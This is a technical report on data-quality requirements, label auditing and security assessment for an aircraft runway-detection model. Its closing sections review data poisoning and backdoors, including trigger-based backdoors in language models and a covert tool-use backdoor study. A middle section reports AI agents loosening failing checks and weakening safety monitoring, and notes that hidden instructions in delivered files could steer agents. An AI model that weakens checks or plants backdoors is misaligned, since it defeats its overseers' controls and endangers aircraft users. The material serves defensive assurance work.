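$$\Delta d \approx \frac{d^2}{fW}\,\delta$$

To a camera with a focal length of 3,500 pixels, a runway 45 m wide appears 28 pixels wide at 3 nautical miles, and a one-pixel error in that width changes the estimated distance by about 200 m. At 1 nautical mile the runway appears 85 pixels wide, and the same error changes the estimate by 22 m. A real system uses all four corners and perhaps other sensors, so its errors should be smaller, but the dependence on distance is reason enough to set separate limits for near and far images. Resizing can also increase the error. Shrinking the image to a quarter of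 its width would raise the effect of a one-pixel error at 3 nautical miles to nearly 800 m.

### Five requirements for the runway detector

A first draft of a data requirement often looks like this: "The dataset shall contain sufficient good-quality images in poor weather." Two reviewers could read it and disagree about whether a given dataset complies. To repair it, the developer has to define poor weather, say how many images are sufficient, and replace "good-quality" with something measurable:

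*The training set shall contain at least 20,000 images, from at least 200 runways, taken when the airport reported visibility between 1,500 and 5,000 m. In each image the runway shall be at least 20 pixels wide. A script shall match every image to the airport's weather report for that time and measure the runway's width from its label.*

The new version can still be wrong, since 20,000 images may be too few. But a reviewer can now see the number and ask for the reasoning behind it.

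The five requirements below follow the same pattern. Their thresholds are illustrative, and a developer would have to justify each one using its own safety assessment and experiments.

| DQR | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Label accuracy | At least 99% of corners lie within 1 pixel of a reference position beyond 2 nautical miles, and within 2 pixels closer in. Fewer than 0.1% of images have a corner more than 5 pixels out | Two people independently re-mark 3,000 random images from each delivery. The developer rejects the delivery if it misses the 99% limit or if any corner is more than 5 pixels out |
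| 2. Completeness | Each of the 10,000 ODD cells holds at least 30 training images from at least five runways | A script counts the images. The developer fills any short cell or removes it from the ODD |
| 3. Representativeness | The share of each weather and light condition in the test set is within a fifth of its expected share in service | A script compares the test set with flight schedules and weather records. For snow, expected on 2% of approaches, 100,000 test images should include 1,600 to 2,400 |
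| 4. Independence | No runway appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. Both landing directions of one strip count as the same runway | A script compares runway identifiers and searches for near-identical images. It must find no overlap |
| 5. Integrity and traceability | Every image and label matches the hash recorded at intake, and every processing step has a record | A script checks all files before each training run. An engineer also rebuilds 1,000 random training images from the originals |

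The first DQR calls for a sample of 3,000 images because, if 0.1% of images had a serious error, the chance of finding none in 3,000 random images would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. A sample with no serious errors therefore gives roughly 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%.

It gives much less confidence about any single runway. To show at the same confidence that no runway has serious errors in more than 1% of its images, the developer would need about 300 clean images from each, or 300,000 in all. A method that takes less work is to calculate where the surveyed corners should appear in every image and have people look at the disagreements.

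Picard and colleagues recommend writing such requirements with experts on the operation, experts on the cameras and recording equipment, and experts on machine learning. This seems sensible for the detector, because a machine learning engineer might not know which airports regularly have snow, and a pilot might not realise that neighbouring video frames can leak from the training set into the test set.

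Durand and colleagues would relax the fifth DQR. For certification, they consider it enough to trace the model and a separate test set, which a quality team keeps hidden from the developers. They reason that many different training sets could produce an acceptable model, so the finished model's performance is what counts. This works for ordinary errors if the test set is good, but it is weak against a backdoor because an ordinary test set is unlikely to contain the attacker's chosen pattern. A developer worried about deliberate poisoning also needs the training data's history.

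### How the security assessment works

For aircraft and their equipment, the method comes from EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020). It deals with "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", in other words hacking that could make an aircraft unsafe. The applicant works through these steps:

1. Describe the security environment, including what the assessment assumes about outside organisations.
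2. List the assets, meaning whatever an attacker could usefully alter or disable.
3. Trace the paths by which an attacker could reach them.
4. Work out the effect on safety if an attack succeeds.
5. Judge how serious the threat is, given the protection already in place.
6. Decide whether the risk is acceptable. If not, add controls and evaluate them.
7. Repeat until every residual risk, the risk left after the controls, is acceptable.

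Whether a threat is acceptable depends on the aircraft. EASA notes that a threat with a major safety effect might be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter. It expects applicants to verify the controls through analysis, robustness testing, inspections and reviews, and, where necessary, tests conducted from an attacker's point of view.

Three industry standards support the method. According to Lomas (2025), in *Pen testing avionics under ED-203a*, ED-202A sets out what to certify, ED-203A explains how, and ED-204A covers aircraft in service. ED-202B, the successor to ED-202A, was published as EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024). It adds a questionnaire for judging the security impact of a change, which could help when the developer retrains the detector. But in July 2026, Papageorgiou (2026), in *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical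 Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*, still named ED-202A as the edition that AMC 20-42 recognises. That notice announced ER-042, which answers common questions about applying ED-202B and ED-203A.

AMC 20-42 fits some threats to an AI system's data poorly. A bribed annotator has permission to edit labels and never touches an aircraft, so that threat fits more naturally in the organisation's Part-IS assessment. A projector beside the runway interferes with the camera through light, without using any network or data port. The developer can avoid arguments about where each threat belongs by using one threat table for both assessments.

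### Who can write to the data

*Evaluating the Security of Aircraft Systems* (2022) separates threat actors from their capabilities and from the weaknesses they exploit. Write access is the most important capability for a data pipeline. Someone who can only read the detector's archive could steal it or study it to plan an attack, but can't change what the model learns from it.

| Who | Needs to write to | Should not be able to write to |
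|---|---|---|
| Camera supplier | Camera software and calibration files | The image archive |
| Labelling contractor | New labels for assigned images | Labels the developer has accepted |
| Developer's engineer | Training set, scripts and trial models | The test set and approved models |
| Cloud administrator | Storage settings and backups, which often means every file | The list of hashes, kept on a separate system |
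| Airline | Recordings from its own aircraft | The training archive |
| Maintenance staff | The detector's storage, to load approved files | The contents of those files |
| AI agents that maintain the pipeline | Temporary copies and proposed changes to scripts | The test set, pass marks, logs and monitoring |

AI agents here are programs that use language models to run commands and edit files with little supervision. A developer might use them to repair failed downloads or update old scripts. An agent told to get the nightly build working could loosen the check that keeps failing, or delete the images that fail it. According to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

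A change made by an AI agent may be neither an attack nor an ordinary slip, and an assessment limited to hostile intent would miss it. Each agent should have its own account, so that engineers can distinguish its changes from a person's, and a person should approve any change to a check. Outsiders may also be able to steer an agent by hiding instructions in the text fields of a delivered file. The developer should therefore treat an agent that reads supplier data as partly exposed to that supplier's influence.

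### A threat table for the runway detector

The next table applies the method to seven threats. A real assessment would contain many more and break each into its separate steps.

| Threat | Effect without controls | Main controls | Test of the controls | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator shifts the corners on every image of one runway | Wrong positions on about 438 approaches a year | Geometric check of every label | Plant 50 shifted labels and count how many the check finds | Shifts too small for the check |
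| Engineer removes hard images from the test set | A faulty model passes and reaches 300 aircraft | Quality team holds the set and counts its images | Remove six images from a copy and see whether the count fails | A dishonest member of the quality team |
| Cloud administrator swaps images and edits the catalogue | The model learns whatever the administrator chose | Hashes on a separate system | Swap a file in a copy of the archive and run the check | A swap before the first hash |
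| AI agent loosens a failing check | Bad images enter the training set | No write access to pass marks; a person approves changes | In an isolated copy, give the agent a build that cannot honestly pass | A reviewer misses one line in a long change |
| Maintenance laptop loads an altered model | Errors on one aircraft, four approaches a day | Aircraft accepts only approved files | Try to load an altered file on a test bench | Theft of the means of approval |
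| Airline recordings contain planted scenes | The next model learns from them | Inspection before any training use | Add known false scenes to a delivery | A few scenes at a time over several years |
| Attacker projects an image onto a runway | False or missed detections at one airport | In-flight checks and the pilot's other guidance | Repeat the attack at a test airfield | Patterns that nobody has tried |

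Severity depends on what the attacker achieves. In the scheme of Durand and colleagues, making the detector miss a runway would be classed as major, and making it report a false position could be hazardous. An attacker would probably aim for the false position. Since EASA does not initially accept machine learning at level B, the developer has to show that the pilot or a conventional system would catch such an error before it became dangerous. That argument fails if a threat in the table could also disable the conventional system.

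Each row includes a test because a control may not work in practice. For example, if the geometric check finds 45 of the 50 planted labels, the developer can examine the other five and may learn that they all mark distant runways where the shift was only two pixels. The developer should run these tests on copies and remove the planted data afterwards to avoid corrupting the real archive.

### Matching protection to the risk

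The assurance level is a first guide to how much protection to apply. At level D, one engineer might approve a change to the dataset and a second might review a sample of changes each month. At level C, it would be reasonable to require a second person's approval for every change and to give an independent team control of the test set. ED-203A separately rates confidence in security measures on a scale from 0 to 3, called the security assurance level (SAL). Lomas warns against confusing it with the assurance levels for general safety. The SAL required depends on the attack and on the other protections in the attack's path, so a level C detector does not automatically need a particular SAL.

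The detector's data all serve the same function, so basing protection on the assurance level alone would still protect some data stores too much and others too little. It also helps to consider how far a single unauthorised change could spread. A change to the test set, the approved model or the scripts that process every image could affect the whole fleet, so these deserve stronger protection than a folder of new, unchecked photographs.

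The probability of an attack is much harder to estimate than that of a disk failure. Disks fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, but nobody has comparable statistics on how often annotators at aviation suppliers are bribed. An attacker can also choose the moment when a fault would do the most harm. One successful attack can put the same fault in all 300 aircraft at once, whereas safety calculations often rely on failures being independent.

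AMC 20-42 avoids part of the problem by letting the applicant judge how difficult an attack would be. Under ED-203A, as Lomas describes it, the assessors consider when the attack is possible, what skill and tools it takes, and what preparation it needs, such as gaining insider knowledge. The resulting protection score runs from 0 to 30. These scores help rank threats, but a score of 20 does not mean twice as safe as 10, and an engineer can't multiply a score by the limit of 1 in 10,000 approaches.

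Under EASA's Part-IS guidance, *AMC & GM to Part-IS.D.OR* (2025), the safety team gives the security team a target likelihood for a successful compromise, based on how severe the consequences would be, and an acceptable level of uncertainty. The security team reports the likelihood and uncertainty it has achieved, along with any new hazards it has found. The two teams repeat the exchange until the risk is acceptable.

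The uncertainty in an attack's estimated probability can easily be larger than the estimate. If one expert puts the chance of a bribed annotator at 1% a year and another at 0.01%, the chance over 20 years is 18% or 0.2%. Averaging the two would hide the disagreement. For the detector, it is more useful to record both figures, then assume that the bribe succeeds and ask what would stop the bad labels from reaching an aircraft. The developer can also require, without estimating any probability, that no single person, company or AI agent be able to change both a piece of data and the check that protects it.

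Any estimate will also go out of date. An attack that takes an expert and custom equipment when the detector enters service may need only free software ten years later. EASA expects the applicant to assess threats that the original assessment did not cover, and to notify operators and the authority of any that prove unacceptable.

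## Checking data and labels before they enter the training set

Written requirements protect the model only if someone tests each delivery of data against them. For the runway detector, suppose a survey company delivers 20,000 images from 400 approaches to 20 runways, with 50 frames from each approach. The developer takes the delivery through seven steps, in this order:

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
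|---|---|---|
| Record the source and calibration | Images with no known flight, camera or owner | A complete record that is wrong |
| Hold the delivery in quarantine | Nothing by itself, but it keeps faulty files out of training | Faults that later checks overlook |
| Check format, units, times and ranges | Unreadable files and impossible values | Wrong values that look plausible |
| Look for duplicates and gaps | Repeated frames, empty fields, lost files | Conditions that nobody photographed |
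| Audit the labels | Common errors | Rare errors, and mistakes the auditors share |
| Split the data into sets | Images of one airport in two sets | A test set with too few airports |
| Approve | Failed checks that nobody resolved | Mistakes in the requirements themselves |

### Recording the source and isolating the delivery

The record for each flight lists the aircraft, the camera, the lens and its focal length, the angle of the camera mount, the source of the timestamps and the version of the labelling instructions. The developer also asks for a camera calibration before and after the flights, because settings can change. If a technician fits a lens with a 2% longer focal length and the record still lists the old lens, a corner 500 pixels from the centre of the image appears 10 pixels away from its computed position. A difference between the two calibrations shows that a setting changed,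 but not on which flight. Comparing them does not detect a setting that someone changed and then restored between the calibrations.

The delivery then waits in quarantine, a separate store that the training scripts can't read. Staff keep the supplier's files as they arrived and make repairs on copies, so a bad repair doesn't destroy the original. They also check the quarantined data for deliberate manipulation, using methods specific to that task.

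### Automatic checks and the errors that pass them

Companies that retrain models regularly often automate checks on each new delivery of data. Engineers write a schema, which lists the fields each record must have and each field's type, unit and permitted range. Software compares every delivery with the schema and with earlier deliveries, and stops the process if, for example, the average image brightness has halved.

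The most useful rules compare one field with another. An aircraft on a 3-degree descent is 97 m, or 318 feet, above the runway when it is 1 nautical mile from the aiming point. If the file gives this height in feet but the script reads it as metres, the value 318 can pass a simple range check. But a height of 318 m at that distance implies a descent angle of nearly 10 degrees, far above the 3.8-degree limit of the approach cone described earlier.

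A rule like this can still miss a difference in how two datasets define distance. Cappi and colleagues measure it to the aiming point. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger version of the same open runway dataset but measures distance to the start of the runway, 300 m before the aiming point. If a developer merges the two datasets and treats the distance fields as equivalent, the aircraft in the example seems to be 1,552 m from the aiming point instead of 1,852 m, and the implied descent angle is 3.6 degrees, which the rule allows. For an aircraft on a 3-degree descent, the mistake pushes the implied angle past the limit only in frames taken within about 1,400 m of the aiming point.

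Clock errors are easier to see in the images than in the timestamps, because a clock that is always one second late still gives regular intervals. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers 72 m in that second. With the 3,500-pixel focal length used earlier, this changes the expected width of a 45 m runway by 0.4 pixels at 3 nautical miles, 3 pixels at 1 nautical mile and more than 50 pixels at 500 m. A mismatch that grows like this along every approach suggests a clock offset, whereas a wrong focal length gives the same percentage error at every distance.

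Cleaning scripts can introduce errors after the data has passed its checks, so the developer should repeat the checks on the scripts' output. The original LARD images carried a watermark, which Cappi and colleagues expected users to remove by cropping 300 pixels from the top and bottom. A script that crops the image without also subtracting 300 from each corner's vertical coordinate leaves every label 300 pixels too low. The developer can catch this error by drawing the labels on a few processed images.

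*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests automated dataset checks on a level D system that identifies military and civilian vehicles from surveillance aircraft. The checks flagged images with unusual properties, such as odd lighting. The assessment also found that some records lacked details of lighting or weather. This gap would be serious for the runway detector, because without those details the developer couldn't count the images in each cell of the ODD.

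Sridhar and colleagues combine automated checks and manual reviews into a weighted score out of 100, and call a score of 90 or more "Optimal Assurance". Such a score seems a poor way to decide whether to accept data. If label accuracy carried a tenth of the weight, a dataset could score zero on it and still reach 90. The runway detector's developer would do better to treat each DQR as a separate pass or fail.

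### Duplicates and gaps

Hashes find only identical files, so the developer needs software that compares image content to find near-identical frames. An aircraft whose camera takes 30 frames a second moves only 2.4 m between frames, which at 3 nautical miles from the runway changes the runway's width in the image by about a hundredth of a pixel. Keeping every frame would make the dataset much larger but add very little information. Cappi and colleagues warn that thousands of similar images per runway may lead to overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples instead of learning what runways have in common. But a dataset with only a few dozen images per runway is less likely to include rare cases.

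The MLEAP project's final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), reviews a simple measure of missing data:

$$C = 1 - \frac{T}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of records and $T$ is the number with at least one missing value. If 500 of the 20,000 images lack a visibility reading, $C$ is 97.5%, but this doesn't indicate whether those 500 images have anything in common. If the weather sensor tended to fail in fog, filling the gaps with the average visibility would raise $C$ to 100% but record foggy images as fairly clear. The report warns that both filling in values and deleting incomplete fields can distort a dataset. It is safer to look up the missing readings in the airport's weather archive, and to leave the field blank if the archive doesn't have them.

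Some types of source leave gaps in the data. The real landing videos in LARD have no recorded distance to the runway, so Cappi and colleagues used the time left before landing instead. That is accurate enough to compare the general spread of distances, but too rough to compute where a runway corner should appear in the image.

### Ambiguous instructions and wrong labels

Many label errors come from instructions that don't cover every case. Suppose annotators are told to "mark the four corners of the runway", but the aircraft is so close that the two near corners lie outside the picture. One annotator may guess where they are, another may click on the edge of the image, and a third may leave them out. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn, 2026), an Airbus-led study of real approach images, reports that on average only 3.4 of a runway's four corners are visible. The study's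 annotations record whether each feature is visible and cut the runway's edges off at the image boundary, so annotators don't have to make up their own rule.

Displaced thresholds cause a similar problem. At some airports the landing area starts well along the pavement, and an annotator could reasonably mark either the painted line or the end of the pavement. The developer can find such ambiguities by having several annotators label the same 200 images before the main work starts, and can then rewrite the instructions wherever they disagree. According to EASA's MLEAP report, vague guidelines and hurried or unqualified annotators lead to errors that can make the data less representative.

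*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), an early measurement of how common label errors are, examined the test sets of ten popular datasets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and people checked them. The study estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. Correcting or removing these labels didn't change how the models ranked.

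Rankings matter less in aviation, where the developer has to demonstrate an absolute failure rate. In a test set of 100,000 images, an error rate of 3.3% means 3,300 wrong labels, far more than the ten misses the illustrative limit allows.

The algorithm in that study, confident learning, looks for labels that a trained model strongly disputes. It works like this:

1. Divide the data into parts and train a model several times, leaving out a different part each time.
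2. Use each model to predict the labels of the part it has not seen.
3. For each class, average the model's confidence in that class over all images that carry its label. This average becomes the class's threshold.
4. Flag an image if the model's confidence in some other class reaches that class's threshold.
5. Ask a person to check the flagged images.

For example, suppose annotators label each image "clear" or "hazy", and the model's average confidence in haze is 70% for the images labelled hazy. If the model is 90% confident that an image labelled clear is hazy, its confidence is above that average, and a person should check the image. For runway corners, the developer can instead measure how far the predicted corner is from the labelled one.

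How the developer divides the data affects which label errors the method can find. If every label on one runway has the same shift, and each part contains some images of that runway, the models learn the shift and their predictions match the bad labels. Keeping all of an airport's images in the same part avoids this. No division helps if an ambiguous instruction has shifted the labels at every airport.

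The MLEAP team later tried Cleanlab, an open-source tool based on confident learning, on a model that detects aircraft damage, such as damage from lightning strikes. Cleanlab reported no problems in the test set. But the set was very small, and the team could not retrain the model on different parts of the data as the method requires, so the trial is weak evidence that the labels are correct or that the tool works.

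### How much a clean audit shows

Even if software screens all the labels, a random audit is still worthwhile because it gives a limit on the number of errors left. Let $p$ be the true share of bad labels. A randomly chosen label is good with probability $1-p$, so the chance that all $n$ labels in a sample are good is $(1-p)^n$. The auditor looks for the value of $p$ at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

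$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 labels, $p$ is about 0.1%, which is the basis for the first DQR's sample size. At that rate, a collection of a million labels would still contain 1,000 bad ones.

The calculation assumes that the auditor draws the labels at random from the whole delivery, decides in advance what counts as an error, and recognises every error in the sample. The limit changes when the result or the method does:

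| Result of checking 3,000 labels | Upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No errors, and all the assumptions hold | 0.10% |
| No errors, but auditors recognise only 80% of bad labels | 0.12% |
| One error | 0.16% |
| No errors, but the sample is 60 whole approaches of 50 frames each | 4.9% |

The last row shows the worst case for an audit that checks complete approaches for convenience. If a clock error spoils all 50 frames of an approach together, checking the 3,000 frames from 60 approaches provides only 60 independent observations. Drawing 3,000 single frames at random from all 400 approaches avoids the problem.

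The 95% figure also applies to only one attempt. A delivery with an error rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing. If the supplier submits it ten times unchanged and the developer draws a new sample each time, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once. The developer should therefore require the supplier to find and correct the cause of a failure before resubmitting.

### Double labelling, expert review and geometric labels

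With double labelling, two annotators mark every image separately and software compares their answers. If each makes a serious error on 2% of images and the errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 0.04%, or 400 in a million. The real figure will probably be higher, because the annotators follow the same instructions and struggle with the same images. Their errors are even less independent if both start from corners suggested by a model and adjust them.

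An expert, such as a pilot or an airport surveyor, can recognise a taxiway that both annotators took for a runway. But at 30 seconds an image, reviewing a million would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly five years of one person's work. It makes more sense to give experts the images on which annotators disagree and the random audit sample. For the audit, experts should mark the runway corners without seeing the existing label, which might influence them.

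Geometric labelling needs no annotator because software computes where the runway's corners should appear in the image, using their surveyed coordinates, the aircraft's position and attitude, and the camera's calibration. Cappi and colleagues wrote that this kind of automatic projection "directly satisfies the requirement for label accuracy".

*LARD 2.0*, which shares several of their authors, gives reason for more caution. Bougacha and colleagues started from an open database of runway corners around the world and found that its positions were usually a few metres out, and sometimes further out where airports had renewed their markings. They say that even a few metres at a corner makes a label unusable. For a sideways position error of $e$ metres at a distance of $d$ metres, the label moves by approximately

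$$\Delta x \approx \frac{f\,e}{d}$$

where $f$ is again the focal length. At 3,500 pixels, an error of 3 m at 2 nautical miles moves the label by 2.8 pixels. The first DQR for the runway detector allows 1 pixel beyond that distance. An error of 0.1 degrees in the aircraft's recorded pitch is worse, since it moves the label by about 6 pixels at any distance.

Bougacha and colleagues corrected the coordinates separately for each image source. They generated a view from directly above each end of every runway and could discard any view that lacked clear markings. A detector trained on 500 hand-labelled images found the corners, and software converted their positions back into coordinates. A developer using real cameras would instead need a precise survey of the runways and accurate records of the aircraft's position.

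Labels computed from the same wrong position all share its error, so comparing them with one another won't reveal it. If the cause affects every flight, as a wrong camera mount angle would, the test labels share the error too, and a model that reproduces it will score well.

The developer needs some labels that don't depend on the recorded position. People could mark 20 images of each runway by hand. If their marks scatter by about 1 pixel, the average difference from the geometric labels over 20 images is accurate to about 0.2 pixels, so a shared 2-pixel shift would be obvious. The same comparison can also reveal an instruction that every annotator misunderstood.

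### Splitting by airport

The fourth DQR requires each runway to appear in only one of the training, validation and test sets. This is difficult when an image shows several runways. The images used by Fritsch and colleagues contain 1.49 labelled runways on average and up to four. If one of two parallel runways belongs to the training set and the other to the test set, an image showing both breaks the rule whichever set it goes into. Fritsch and colleagues avoid this by keeping all images of an airport in the same set, as do Bougacha and colleagues. The runway detector's developer should do the same, and add new images of a known airport to the set that already contains it.

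Splitting the data by airport also shows how much independent evidence a test set contains. Fritsch and colleagues trained on 6,730 images from 95 airports and tested on 683 images from only 38 approaches to ten airports. That may be enough to compare methods of detecting runway edges, which was the study's purpose, but it would not establish how a product performs at unfamiliar airports.

By the audit formula, a model that worked at all ten airports could still fail at up to 26% of airports, at 95% confidence, if the ten were chosen at random. *LARD 2.0* reserves about half of its 260 airports for testing. The same perfect result at 130 airports would lower the limit to 2.3%.

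### What MLEAP found about completeness and representativeness

After the split, the developer checks whether each set covers the right conditions in the right proportions. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years studying how to do this in the MLEAP project for EASA. The final report gives their views, not the agency's. They identified more than 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness and reviewed more than 80 references, but none of the methods they tested could isolate even a few of those factors.

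One team checked how well speakers were represented in 75,836 recordings of air traffic control speech. Women made 25% of the recordings, compared with a reference figure of 4.9% for women among pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians worldwide. By role, women made 5.6% of the pilots' recordings, close to the 5% reference for pilots, but 49.5% of the controllers' recordings, against a reference of 20%. The team found no reference figures for accents, but judged their representation inadequate because so many of the recordings were in the French group.

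A runway dataset could have the same kind of hidden imbalance if it contained the expected 2% of snow images but they all came from two airports. The developer should therefore count the images for each combination of conditions as well as for each condition separately.

In a second test, the team examined data for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. They divided 94 million records into risk categories by the distance between the two aircraft, and almost 95% fell into the "safe" category. The report attributes this to badly chosen categories rather than a fault in the data. The team also judged intruder speeds below stalling speed, down to zero, to be unrepresentative. But a helicopter can hover, so an expert might have kept those records. Both results suggest that someone who knows the operation should define the categories before anyone counts the data.

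The two properties also conflict. A model may need many examples of a rare condition to learn it, but adding them makes the dataset less like normal service. This is a good reason to treat the training and test sets differently. The runway detector's DQRs do this by requiring a minimum number of examples per cell for training and realistic proportions for testing.

EASA's MLEAP report concludes that developers should never rely on a single method of checking data. It recommends checking the data before training and then using the trained model to look for weaknesses that those checks missed. A reasonable first step would be to require developers to document how they assessed whether the data were complete and representative, and why they chose that approach, so that experts could judge whether the assessment was sufficient.

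### Bought, open and synthetic data

When the developer buys data, the contract should specify the acceptance tests as well as the number of images. The survey company's contract should state the DQRs, the audit size, the rule on resubmission and the records required for each flight. It should also require the supplier to announce any change of camera, processing software, subcontractor or labelling instructions before the next delivery. If the supplier uses AI to suggest labels, it should name the model and identify the images it was used on. To track each annotator's accuracy, the developer can include a few hundred images with well-established labels among those it sends to annotators.

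Open datasets come without such a contract, so the developer has to do more of the checking. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* compared LARD's 12,212 training images with the approach cone that defined its ODD and found that only 7,868, about 64%, were inside the cone. The study removed the rest before training.

Images just outside the ODD are simple to remove, but they can be useful. Bougacha and colleagues compared two models on 8,178 runways that lay slightly outside their ODD. A model trained only on runways inside the ODD detected 4,632 of them, while one trained on both kinds detected 7,808. The second model had a lower detection score inside the ODD, 0.63 instead of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because the test counted its extra detections as false alarms. For the runway detector, it would make sense to keep such images, label them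 "outside ODD", and exclude them from the completeness count. The developer could then test whether training on them helps.

Synthetic images from a simulator or virtual globe can fill gaps cheaply, but the tool limits what they can show. Google Earth Studio could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so Cappi and colleagues narrowed their ODD to clear daylight. That was reasonable for a research dataset, but a developer whose customers land in winter weather would need another source of images.

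Bougacha and colleagues also tested how well training on one image source carries over to others. A model trained only on images from the X-Plane flight simulator did well on X-Plane images and poorly on those from the other four sources. Training on all five gave the best average result. Since all five sources are virtual globes or simulators, the experiment doesn't show how any of the models would perform on images from a real camera. Cappi and colleagues left the comparison between synthetic and real images for future work.

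The developer should therefore mark every synthetic image as such and build the main test set from real ones. It can train the detector with and without the synthetic images and compare the two versions on real approaches to airports absent from both training sets. If the synthetic snow scenes don't improve detection of real snowy runways, the developer shouldn't count them towards the minimum of 30 images per cell.

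### Approving the delivery

Someone who did not collect or label the data should make the final decision to accept the delivery, accept part of it or return it to the supplier, and should record the reason for any exception. Partial acceptance needs care because rejected images are rarely a random selection. *LARD 2.0* could have contained about 150,000 images, but only about 110,000 remained after quality control. Some were rejected because the camera position was inside the surrounding terrain, which probably affects mountain airports most.

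If the runway detector's developer rejects all the images from two of the 20 runways, it should repeat the completeness and representativeness checks on the remaining 18,000 images. Once the approver accepts the delivery, the developer hashes the files so that it can detect any later change to their contents. Any later correction goes through the same checks as new data.

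## Detecting and limiting deliberate poisoning

Poisoning differs from ordinary mistakes because the attacker can study the developer's acceptance checks and choose changes that pass them. A delivery with a low measured error rate can therefore still contain poison. To choose a defence, the developer has to consider what the attacker wants the model to do and how many poisoned images that would take.

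### What poisoning can do to a model

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) separates four types of poisoning. The table applies them to the runway detector.

| Type | Effect | Example | Would the ordinary test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Worse performance on almost everything | Random shifts in many labels make every computed position less accurate | Usually, because the score drops |
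| Targeted poisoning | Wrong answers on a few chosen inputs | The model misplaces the runway at one airport | Only if the test set contains that airport |
| Backdoor poisoning | Wrong answers when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is in the image | The model misplaces any runway with a certain object beside it | Rarely, because test images lack the trigger |
| Model poisoning | Any of these effects, through direct changes to the model | An intruder edits the weights after training | It depends on the change |

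NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against", and splitting the data by airport can make it harder to detect. If an attacker poisons the training images of one airport, that airport can't also be in the test set, so the test won't reveal the error. The developer can keep a few extra images of each training airport, taken by a different supplier, and use them only to look for such errors.

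The attacker may control the images but not their labels. NIST calls this clean-label poisoning and considers it the more realistic case, although it typically requires more poisoned examples. It could happen to the runway detector if one company takes the photographs and another labels them. A geometric check of the labels would not detect this poisoning, because the labels are correct.

Most research on backdoors concerns classifiers, which give one answer per image. An object detector also reports where things are, so it can fail in more ways. *ODPure* (2026) describes detectors that give an object the wrong class, miss it or report an object where there is none. For a landing aid, shifted corners may be worse than any of these, since the safety assessment described earlier rates a false position as more severe than a missed runway.

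### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

A backdoored model has low error on its corrupted training set and on new clean images, as *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) explains. If none of the detector's 100,000 test images contains the trigger, the backdoor adds no misses to the test result.

Testing on images from the same poisoned delivery won't reveal the backdoor. Any images that contain the trigger also carry the attacker's labels, so the planted error counts as a correct answer. The developer would need correctly labeled images that contain the trigger, and can't make them without knowing what the trigger is. The trigger may also look ordinary. NIST mentions face-recognition backdoors that used sunglasses and earrings.

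### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Gu and colleagues introduced backdoor poisoning in 2017 with BadNets. According to NIST, they added a small patch to some training images and relabeled those images as a class they chose. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. The experiment showed that the attack was possible, but not that an outsider could get altered images into a real training set.

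Carlini and colleagues (2023) examined the poisoning of datasets collected from the web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) summarises their work, in which they argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would poison about 0.27% of DOLMA, a common training set for language models.

Researchers had usually measured poison as a share of the training data, which implied that larger datasets were safer. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

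With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

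The figure of 250 does not apply to every backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs attempting to plant a backdoor that would make a small language model use software tools covertly. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750, even when poisoned examples made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common only at about 1,000 or more. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, and further training on clean text weakened one of their backdoors.

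These experiments don't settle how many images it takes to poison a vision model. For the YOLO-v3 object detector, *CIS-BA* (2025) found that attack success levelled off once poison exceeded 0.9% of the training images. For a model that handles both images and text, *BackdoorVLM* (2025) found that some image triggers were weak at 1% poison but all were reliable at about 5%. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that the backdoor failed completely at 0.1% poison in a similar model.

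In a dataset of a million images, 0.1% would be 1,000 images and 0.9% would be 9,000. But these results come from varying the share of poisoned images, so they can't show whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number. If it depends on the number, as it does in the language experiments, then applying the percentages to a larger dataset overstates how many images an attacker must poison. There may be no number of poisoned examples too small to do harm, even in principle. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough for some simple models, though it proves only that such an attack is mathematically possible, not that it would be practical against a camera system.

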